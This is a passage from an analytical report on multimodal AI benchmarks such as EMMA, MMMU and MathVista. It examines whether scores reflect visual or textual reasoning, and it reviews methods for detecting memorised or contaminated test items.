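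*Seed2.0*, ByteDance Seed's results page for its models, lists the highest scores since then, with Seed2.0 Pro at 72.0%, GPT-5.2 at 69.4%, Gemini 3 Pro at 66.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 60.4%. A later ByteDance Seed table labels the model "0215", which dates it to mid-February 2026, so the experts' lead had shrunk to about six points in 13 months.

The experts' lead over Seed2.0 Pro could be somewhat larger if the scores are for the full benchmark, where chemistry makes up 42% of the items, compared with 25% in EMMA-mini. Weighting the experts' four subject scores by each subject's share of the full set gives about 81%, which would put them nine points ahead.

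On either reading, the gap had not quite closed by February 2026. ByteDance's later table omits EMMA, but models have improved on other multimodal tests since then, and a current model may well match the experts on EMMA. Even so, a high score on EMMA would not show that models reason about images as well as people do. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on what they call intuitive visual reasoning. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, while people scored 93.1%.

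### What o1 got wrong

Hao and colleagues classified all of o1's errors on the mathematics and coding parts of EMMA-mini, 59 and 47 respectively.

| Type of error | Errors | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | 56 | 52.83% | failing to simulate a process in three dimensions |
| Perception | 32 | 30.19% | misreading what the figure shows |
| Reasoning on text | 10 | 9.43% | a slip in calculation or logic |
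| Missing knowledge | 8 | 7.55% | misusing a programming function |

The EMMA paper concludes that visual reasoning is the main bottleneck. But its error table leaves out the 60 errors o1 made in chemistry and the 51 it made in physics. The chemistry errors alone outnumber those classed as visual reasoning errors, and about four fifths of the chemistry items in the full benchmark involve counting bonds or recognising structures. If most of those errors were misreadings, perception could be a more common cause of error overall than visual reasoning.

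The boundary between visual and textual reasoning is also doubtful. In one of the printed errors, each half of a figure contains 3 red, 5 blue and 8 white triangles. When the upper half folds down onto the lower, two red pairs, three blue pairs and two red-white pairs coincide. The question asks how many white pairs coincide, and o1 answered seven.

The text is enough to solve this problem. Each half has one red and two blue triangles left, all of which must lie on white ones. That accounts for three of the eight white triangles in each half, so five white pairs coincide. Hao and colleagues attribute o1's mistake partly to ignoring a constraint from the image, the rule about three blue pairs. But that rule is in the text of the question, so o1's mistake was in reasoning about text.

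### Other reasons an item can survive

EMMA includes the triangle problem even though it can be solved without the figure. If it went through the same filter as the other problems from existing sets, it was kept because three models from 2024 could not solve it, with or without a good caption. An item about the net of a cube, a flat shape that folds into the cube, shows the same weakness more clearly. Four numbered squares form a row, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 5 above the 2 and 6 below the 3. The task is to find the sums of the numbers on opposite faces.

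GPT-4o described this net correctly, but OpenAI's o1-preview, working from that description, answered 7, 7 and 7. The correct sums are 4, 6 and 11. Squares two apart in a row of four fold into opposite faces, which pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 and leaves 5 with 6. Hao and colleagues rightly call o1-preview's error a failure of spatial reasoning. It does not show that the item needs the image, because a better reasoner could solve it from the same description.

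Zhang and colleagues warn that with a narrow choice of models, the weaknesses of those models can be mistaken for properties of the items. EMMA's filter used three models, and the coding items started from charts that two models could not reproduce. Part of the rise from 46% to 72% may therefore reflect better reasoning on text.

Other items survived because GPT-4o described them badly. The best evidence is the 124 object-counting items, all from MathVista. In one, the solver has to remove all the large rubber spheres and all the big shiny cylinders from a scene and count what is left. With a correct list of the objects, this is simple arithmetic. Yet an item survived only if all three models got it wrong at least six times out of ten when working from GPT-4o's captions. With the pictures and no chain of thought, InternVL2.5-78B got 81% of these items right and GPT-4o got 59%. The captions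 must often have left out or misstated something that the models could see.

Two of the errors printed in the paper show how this happens. One question shows a mushroom cut in half and asks what picture the rearranged halves could make. GPT-4o's caption misstated whether the halves in each option had been flipped, rotated or swapped. Another question asks which of five graphs shows the acceleration of an object falling through air. GPT-4o described two of the graphs in identical words. o1-preview, which had only the caption, noticed this and picked the wrong one. A sentence about how quickly each curve falls would have distinguished them. GPT-4o's captions were also poor in the SeePhys competition entry, where o3 did much worse with them than with the figures. Keeping the items that such captions fail to convey therefore partly selects for figures that are hard to read.

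The bond-counting and structure-recognition questions, which make up a third of EMMA, may be perception tasks. In the bond-counting error printed in the paper, o1 found 17 bonds in a structure that has 21, and the official solution consists of counting the bonds marked on the diagram. Hao and colleagues argue that the task takes knowledge of chemistry and several steps. Recognising the bonds does take some knowledge, but a competent student would list them if asked only to describe the molecule.

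In structure recognition, the solver usually has to choose the SMILES expression that matches a drawing of a molecule. A SMILES expression is a line of text that specifies a molecule's atoms and the bonds between them, so the right answer is a complete caption of the figure. These items test whether a model can translate a drawing into symbols. That skill is useful to a chemist, but it doesn't depend on visual information that text can't capture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly, got 67% of the structure items right but only 7% of the bond-counting items, partly because the latter have no options to choose from.

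### Does some spatial content resist description?

Hao and colleagues can reply that these cases are exceptions and that EMMA's core is spatial. People solve a rotation or folding problem by picturing the movement, and the team observed that models often failed on 2D transformations when given only a description. According to their slides, experts also tended to draw quick sketches, while models such as o3 wrote out long, structured steps.

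Any diagram can in principle be put into words, because a list of coordinates can specify every line in it. The argument that some problems need images is stronger as a claim about effort. A description of a tangled maze or a shaded pattern may contain every fact and still be too long to work from, while someone looking at the picture sees the answer at once. A solver who can use only words is therefore at a disadvantage on such items.

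To find out how many of EMMA's items are like this, researchers could give the same model each item twice, once with the figure and once with a description of it that people have checked for errors and for hints about the solution. Repeating each version several times would reduce the effect of lucky guesses.

| With the figure | With the checked description | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
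| Right | Right | Words are enough, though the model may still have used the image |
| Wrong | Right | The model misread the figure or did not use what it read |
| Right | Wrong | The image helped in a way that the description did not |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the reasoning or the knowledge |

EMMA would isolate reasoning with images if the successes of strong current models fell mostly in the third row. If they fell mostly in the first, a high score would be evidence only that the models can read figures and reason in words. Items in the fourth row would need retesting with stronger models, because an item that every model fails today could turn out like the cube net.

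People could take a similar test, as Zhang and colleagues' annotators did on other benchmarks with only the question or only the image. Giving a group the question and a checked description would show whether people can answer from the words alone. The researchers would also need to watch for sketching, because a person who draws the cube net from its description and then imagines folding it has reasoned visually without the benchmark's picture.

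## Textbook and competition questions as a source of memorised answers

If a model's training data includes EMMA's cube-net item and its answer, the model will get the item right whether it is given the figure or a description, and perhaps when it is given neither. None of the comparisons so far would show that it had memorised the answer. How likely a model is to have seen an item and its answer depends on where the items come from, and most come from material published to teach or examine students.

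### Where the items come from

MMMU's questions come from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. Such questions circulate for years because lecturers reuse them and study websites post them with their answers. MathVision takes its problems from mathematics competitions and OlympiadBench from olympiads, and the contest papers and solutions usually go online soon afterwards.

MathVista kept the answers to 5,141 of its 6,141 items private, but this gives limited protection against memorisation because only 735 items were new. The other 5,406 (88%) came from existing datasets. Most of these were public with their answers, and several are standard training material for multimodal models. A developer may therefore have trained on MathVista items without downloading the benchmark.

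Items also travel from one benchmark to the next, as EMMA's and MathVerse's did, so one leaked source can raise several scores at once.

Even when a textbook question has not leaked, its text alone often suggests what the figure shows, as it did for Llama-3-70B with the bacteriophage, because textbook figures follow conventions. Inferring the figure this way is easy to mistake for memorisation, but it is not item recall, because a model can do it without having seen the item.

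### What training-data filters miss

Careful developers remove benchmark items from a multimodal model's training data. A common method deletes a training example only if its image and its text both match a benchmark item. Requiring both keeps the filter from deleting too much, because "What is the value of x?" accompanies thousands of unrelated diagrams, and one photograph may appear in several harmless datasets with different questions.

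Most multimodal models start from a language model trained on a large amount of text. That text may include a forum thread where someone quotes an exam question without its figure and works out the answer. A filter for matching image-text pairs doesn't examine this text, and would have no image to compare if it did.

Developers can filter the text separately by deleting passages that share long runs of words with a benchmark. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, note that some developers of early large models did this but that many recent models come with no report of it. (VLMs are vision-language models.) Matching runs of words should work better for MMMU's long questions than for MathVista's short ones, which often contain no distinctive phrase. It also misses translations and rewordings.

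A model can therefore memorise an answer either from text or from an image and a question together. If it learned the answer from text, it can produce it without the figure, but if it learned it from an image and a question together, it may need the image to recall it.

### Questions too new to remember

A model cannot have memorised a question that was unpublished when its training data was collected. Annual competitions provide such questions. The organisers of the Math Kangaroo, an international multiple-choice contest for school pupils, keep the problems secret until the day of the contest.

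In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe turning the 2025 contest into a benchmark for MathArena, the platform where they test models in mathematics. They chose the Albanian version because its pictures were the clearest, translated the problems into English and made a screenshot of each one with its text, figure and five options. The set has 168 problems for six age groups. The table compares models' scores on this set with their scores on text competitions, most of which are much harder for people.

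| Model | Kangaroo 2025 | Text competitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.9% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.4% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.3% | 78.3% |

These scores do not rule out recall, because all four models came out in 2026, most of a year after the contest. Countries choose the Kangaroo problems jointly and then translate and adapt them, so a model's training data could include another version of a problem even if the English translation from Albanian is new. Dekoninck and colleagues have since retired the benchmark and their other competition sets because of saturation and concerns about contamination.

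The pattern of errors is evidence against recall as the main explanation. All four models had roughly the same opportunity to see the paper, yet their scores differ by up to 23 points. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that models frequently fail on problems that require reasoning directly with the picture instead of first putting it into words. Memorised answers would not explain why models fail on those problems in particular.

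*Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on older Kangaroo papers, from 2014 to 2024, in English, French, Spanish and Catalan. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 45.4% on questions with images and 75.9% on questions without. GPT-4o scored 40.2% and 65.3%. No model appears in both this study and the one on the 2025 papers, so the scores allow only a rough comparison.

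A low score limits how much a model can have recalled. With five options, blind guessing gets 20% right, so Gemini 2.0 Flash could have scored 45.4% on the image questions by recalling about 32% of them and guessing the rest. It can't have recalled more than that unless it did worse than guessing on the others, and any question it solved lowers the figure. A high score sets no useful limit, since the same calculation for GPT-5.5 on the 2025 paper gives 94%.

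Igualde-Sáez and colleagues also gave the models the tests that pupils in the Valencian region took in the first week of April, when the problems were new. They report that Gemini and GPT-4o did about as well as on earlier years' papers, and conclude that the models reason instead of relying on memory. Comparing the same models on old and new questions of the same type is the right approach, but they give no numbers for it. A single Kangaroo paper has only 30 questions, which gives a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the comparison could miss a moderate contribution from recall.

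### Benchmarks that keep changing

A new test does not stay new for long, so MathArena now relies on questions that its team extracts from recent research papers. For ArXivMath, which asks for final answers, the team publishes a new edition every month and retires it after three months. Models can run programs but have no internet access, because otherwise they could look up the source paper without having to remember anything.

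Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, which suggests that their precautions work. The result is less informative about MMMU, because developers usually finish collecting training data some months before a release. An edition published shortly before a model came out was therefore probably not in its training data either, whereas a textbook question has had years to spread.

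Differences between editions are also hard to interpret. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 64.2% on the September 2026 edition of ArXivMath and 45.7% on the October one. An edition has about 50 questions, so the drop is just under two standard errors. The other four models in the main results also scored one to seven points lower in October. A harder edition would explain that better than a leak, which would help some models more than others.

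The three current MathArena benchmarks cover text problems. A live counterpart to MMMU would need new figures every month, and someone would have to check that each question depends on its figure.

### Redrawing the picture

Instead of writing new questions, researchers can change old ones so that the remembered answer is wrong. Park and colleagues do this by changing the image:

1. They pick one of the wrong options at random to be the new correct answer.
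2. GPT-4o receives the original image, the question and both answers, and describes how the picture would have to look for the new answer to be right.
3. An image generator redraws the picture from this description, using the outlines of the original as a guide.
4. People discard any result that does not have one clear answer.

In one original item, a photograph shows a road with a speed limit sign, and the correct answer is 35. In the redrawn version, the sign shows 45. A model that reads the sign will change its answer, while a model that has memorised the item will probably still choose 35. Park and colleagues classify a model as contaminated if its accuracy is lower on the redrawn items than on the originals.

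To check the method, they deliberately contaminated two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, by training them on the benchmark items for one, two or three passes. The table shows some of the results on MMStar, where about 500 of the 1,500 items remained after the last step.

| Model | Original items | Redrawn items | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, untouched | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
| LLaVA, one pass | 41.8% | 33.3% | −8.5 |
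| LLaVA, three passes | 50.7% | 37.0% | −13.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, untouched | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL, one pass | 89.9% | 60.4% | −29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% | −43.0 |

A contaminated model can score 99% on a benchmark and 56% on an easier version of it. The method also worked when the team trained the models on reworded questions, which a search for identical text would miss. It needs only the model's answers, so anyone could apply it to a commercial model.

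The untouched models did much better on the redrawn items, partly because the generator tends to make the decisive detail larger and clearer. The test can therefore miss light contamination, because a model that recalls only a minority of the items could gain more from the easier pictures than it loses when its memorised answers stop helping. The untouched LLaVA and Qwen2-VL passed, which is stronger evidence against heavy contamination than against light contamination.

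In another experiment, the team imitated a leak in a large training set by mixing the 765 items of RealWorldQA into 665,000 other examples and training LLaVA on the mixture once. The resulting model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the redrawn ones. Park and colleagues count this as a successful detection, but the drop is eight questions out of 440. More importantly, LLaVA without this training had scored 52.1% on the originals, so a single exposure among hundreds of thousands of examples did not raise the score. Larger models memorise more easily, so we cannot assume that the same holds for the leading ones.

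This method works only when the picture determines the answer, so it cannot be used on MMMU questions such as the one about the Grange. Image generators also have trouble with lettering and complex geometry, which make up much of a circuit diagram or a labelled graph. Park and colleagues ran the test on MMStar and RealWorldQA, so their results do not measure how far models have memorised MMMU or MathVista.

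### Changing the numbers or the language

A program can alter mathematical figures more reliably than an image generator can. In *DynaMath* (2025), Zou, Guo and colleagues wrote 501 questions as short programs that draw a new figure and calculate a new answer each time they run. Ten versions of each question help test whether a model has a method or only a memorised answer. Changing the resistor in the circuit question is a smaller test of the same kind.

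Models got every version of a question right much less often than one might expect from their average accuracy. This shows that they are unreliable, but it is weak evidence of recall. A model that had memorised nothing and had an independent 80% chance of solving each of ten versions would solve all ten only 11% of the time. A more specific sign of recall is that a model gets the published version right and does clearly worse on the new ones.

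Translating a question changes its wording but not the problem, so it should reduce recall that depends on the wording. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) took 210 questions from *VMMU*, their Vietnamese benchmark of 2,548 multiple-choice questions with figures, and translated them into English, including the text inside the figures. The average score of five commercial models fell from 78.1% to 75.6%, a small loss that they attribute to terms that do not translate exactly.

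The drop was much larger for KMMMU, the Korean benchmark. Lee and colleagues translated into English 200 questions that depend on Korean law, institutions or terminology. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 29.0%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 58.0% to 40.0%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models lack local knowledge and that translation removes the terms that connect a question to it. This is plausible because Korean law distinguishes categories that English merges. But recall of the Korean exam questions would produce the same drop, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

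### Asking for the rest of the question

Another way to check for memorised questions is a prefix-completion test, in which the model receives the beginning of a benchmark question and has to continue it. If it reproduces the rest word for word, the question was almost certainly in its training data.

Lee and colleagues used prefix completion to test KMMMU for contamination, and they think the result reduces the concern. They add that the test cannot rule out that models saw the source documents or near copies, because developers do not disclose all their training data.

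A model, like a person, may recognise an exam question and remember that the answer was C without being able to recite the question. Several methods that look for memorised wording performed poorly when Park and colleagues tried them on models they had deliberately contaminated. A model's failure to complete a question is therefore weak evidence that it has not seen it.

Lee and colleagues also expect less contamination because they digitised many of the questions from PDF documents, which web crawlers collect less readily than ordinary pages. However, they collected the national technical qualification questions, which span 15 years and 252 exams, by crawling the web, so any developer's crawler could have collected them too.

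### Believing the model when it claims to remember

A model's answer sometimes includes an unprompted statement that it has seen the question before. VMMU is well suited to studying this because five of its seven subjects come from Vietnam's national school-leaving exam, which hundreds of thousands of pupils take and discuss online.

Dang and colleagues removed the figures and sorted two models' responses by how they reached the answer. None of Claude Sonnet 4.0's responses included a claim to remember the question. Gemini 3 Pro's responses included one for 253 questions, about a tenth of the benchmark, and 54.15% of those answers were correct. That is well above the 26% expected from guessing, but below the model's 67.7% accuracy on questions where it used knowledge of the subject or eliminated options.

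Dang and colleagues then checked all 253 claims against the original exams and confirmed 56. Removing those 56 items changed the mean accuracy of five models, this time given the figures, by 0.06 points. They conclude that contamination is small and does not affect their findings.

The size of the change is less informative than it looks, because the 56 removed items are only 2.2% of the benchmark. Even if Gemini 3 Pro had answered all of them correctly from memory, removing them would have lowered its score by only about 0.3 points. Its score rose from 86.33% to 86.43%, which implies that it had answered about 46 of the 56 correctly. That is 82%, slightly below its accuracy on the rest, so the model apparently did not know the answers to all the exam questions it demonstrably recognised.

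The number of confirmed items is a minimum, because a model can remember an answer without mentioning it. The Stanford study of missing images also showed that a model's written explanation is a poor guide to how it reached an answer, so some of the responses that Dang and colleagues classified as reasoning may have begun with a remembered answer.

Shuffling the answer options in a separate check changed accuracy by 0.33 points on average, so models were not relying on a remembered option letter. This check does not detect a model that remembers the content of the right option.

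They also removed the 497 questions that all five models had answered correctly without the figure. This lowered the average score by 3.9 points, far more than removing the recognised items did. Five models guessing independently among four options would all be right on only about one question in a thousand, so luck explains almost none of the 497. Most are probably answerable from general knowledge, but silent recall could account for some.

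### Naming the benchmark

Asadi and colleagues also found that naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy. The name contains no information about any particular question, so the model must have associated something with it in training. That could be the questions themselves, or articles about the benchmark from which the model learned what kinds of question to expect and how to format an answer. Alternatively, the name may simply indicate an exam and lead the model to work more carefully.

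Researchers could separate these explanations by naming the wrong benchmark. If any well-known name gives the same gain, the model is reacting to being tested. If only the right name helps, the model has learned something about that benchmark in particular. Researchers could then compare the gain on public items with the gain on new items that the same team wrote in the same style, since only the public items can be in the training data.

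Models may learn the style of a benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues generated almost 6,000 questions from older papers, using the methods behind two of their benchmarks, and trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B on them. Its accuracy rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv, which tests whether models notice that a mathematical claim is false. The model was not recalling test questions, because the training questions were different. The gains may come partly from better mathematics and partly from familiarity with how such questions look.

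### Why a drop without the image does not clear a benchmark

For *PISA-Bench*, Haller, Barth and colleagues (2025) collected 122 questions with images from PISA, the OECD's international test for 15-year-olds. The questions come from tests of 2012 and earlier, which have been on the web for more than a decade. The researchers infer that contamination does not explain the scores, because accuracy drops without the images and a model with memorised answers would not need them.

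Removing the image can detect a model that learned the answers from text, but the test fails for one that learned the image, question and answer together. Without the image, the input no longer matches what that model learned, so its accuracy may fall just as it would for a model that relies on reading the figure.

Park and colleagues produced this case by training LLaVA on MMStar for three passes. The model's accuracy with the images rose from 37.8% to 50.7%, while its accuracy without them fell from 19.4% to 8.7%. Someone who ran only the test without images would have concluded that the contaminated model depended on the images more than the original did and was therefore clean. Most of the other contaminated versions of LLaVA did better without the images than the original, so the check catches some contamination but cannot rule it out.

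Haller and colleagues took other steps that may reduce recall, though for other reasons. GPT-4o rephrased questions where necessary and wrote missing answer options, so some of the wording differs from the published tests. The team also translated the questions into five languages. GPT-4o scored 71.0% in English and 3.8 points less on average in the other languages, a difference within one standard error of a single score. However, the team kept the original images, so a model could still recognise any it had memorised. Redrawing them would be a better test. For example, one item shows some dice and asks how they look from above, and rearranging the dice would change the answer.

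### How much of a score could be recall

The argument that recall plays a large role rests mostly on models having had the opportunity to memorise the answers. The questions in MMMU and MathVista have been public for years, in their original sources or in the benchmarks themselves, and developers rarely disclose enough to show that they removed them from the training data. Deliberate training on a benchmark can raise a small model's score to 99%, but LLaVA gained nothing from seeing the items once in a large training set.

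The direct measurements (the new Kangaroo test and VMMU's self-reports, translations and shuffled options) all found little recall. Each test could miss some recall, but they would miss different kinds. Models could recall answers without reporting it, but that recall would also have to survive translation. Recall from images could survive translation, but it should have raised the models' scores on old Kangaroo figures, and those scores stayed below 50%. For recall to contribute much, all of the tests would have to miss it, which seems unlikely for the models and benchmarks they cover. None of them covers MMMU or MathVista, and most used models from before 2026.

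Whether a benchmark score reflects recall also depends on what counts as recall. A student who works through 20 years of past papers learns which methods the examiners like and how their diagrams look, and we consider the improvement legitimate. A model that has trained on many similar questions may have gained the same kind of knowledge. If it can solve a new circuit problem because it has trained on hundreds of others, its MMMU score is fair evidence that it knows the subject.

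For MMMU, the most direct test would be to compare a model's score with its score on a set of unpublished questions matched in subject, difficulty and type of figure. The gap between the two scores would be an estimate of recall, as long as the sets were equally hard. For a model that scores about 85%, each set would need roughly 1,100 questions before a gap of three points exceeded two standard errors, far more than the 168 in Kangaroo 2025.
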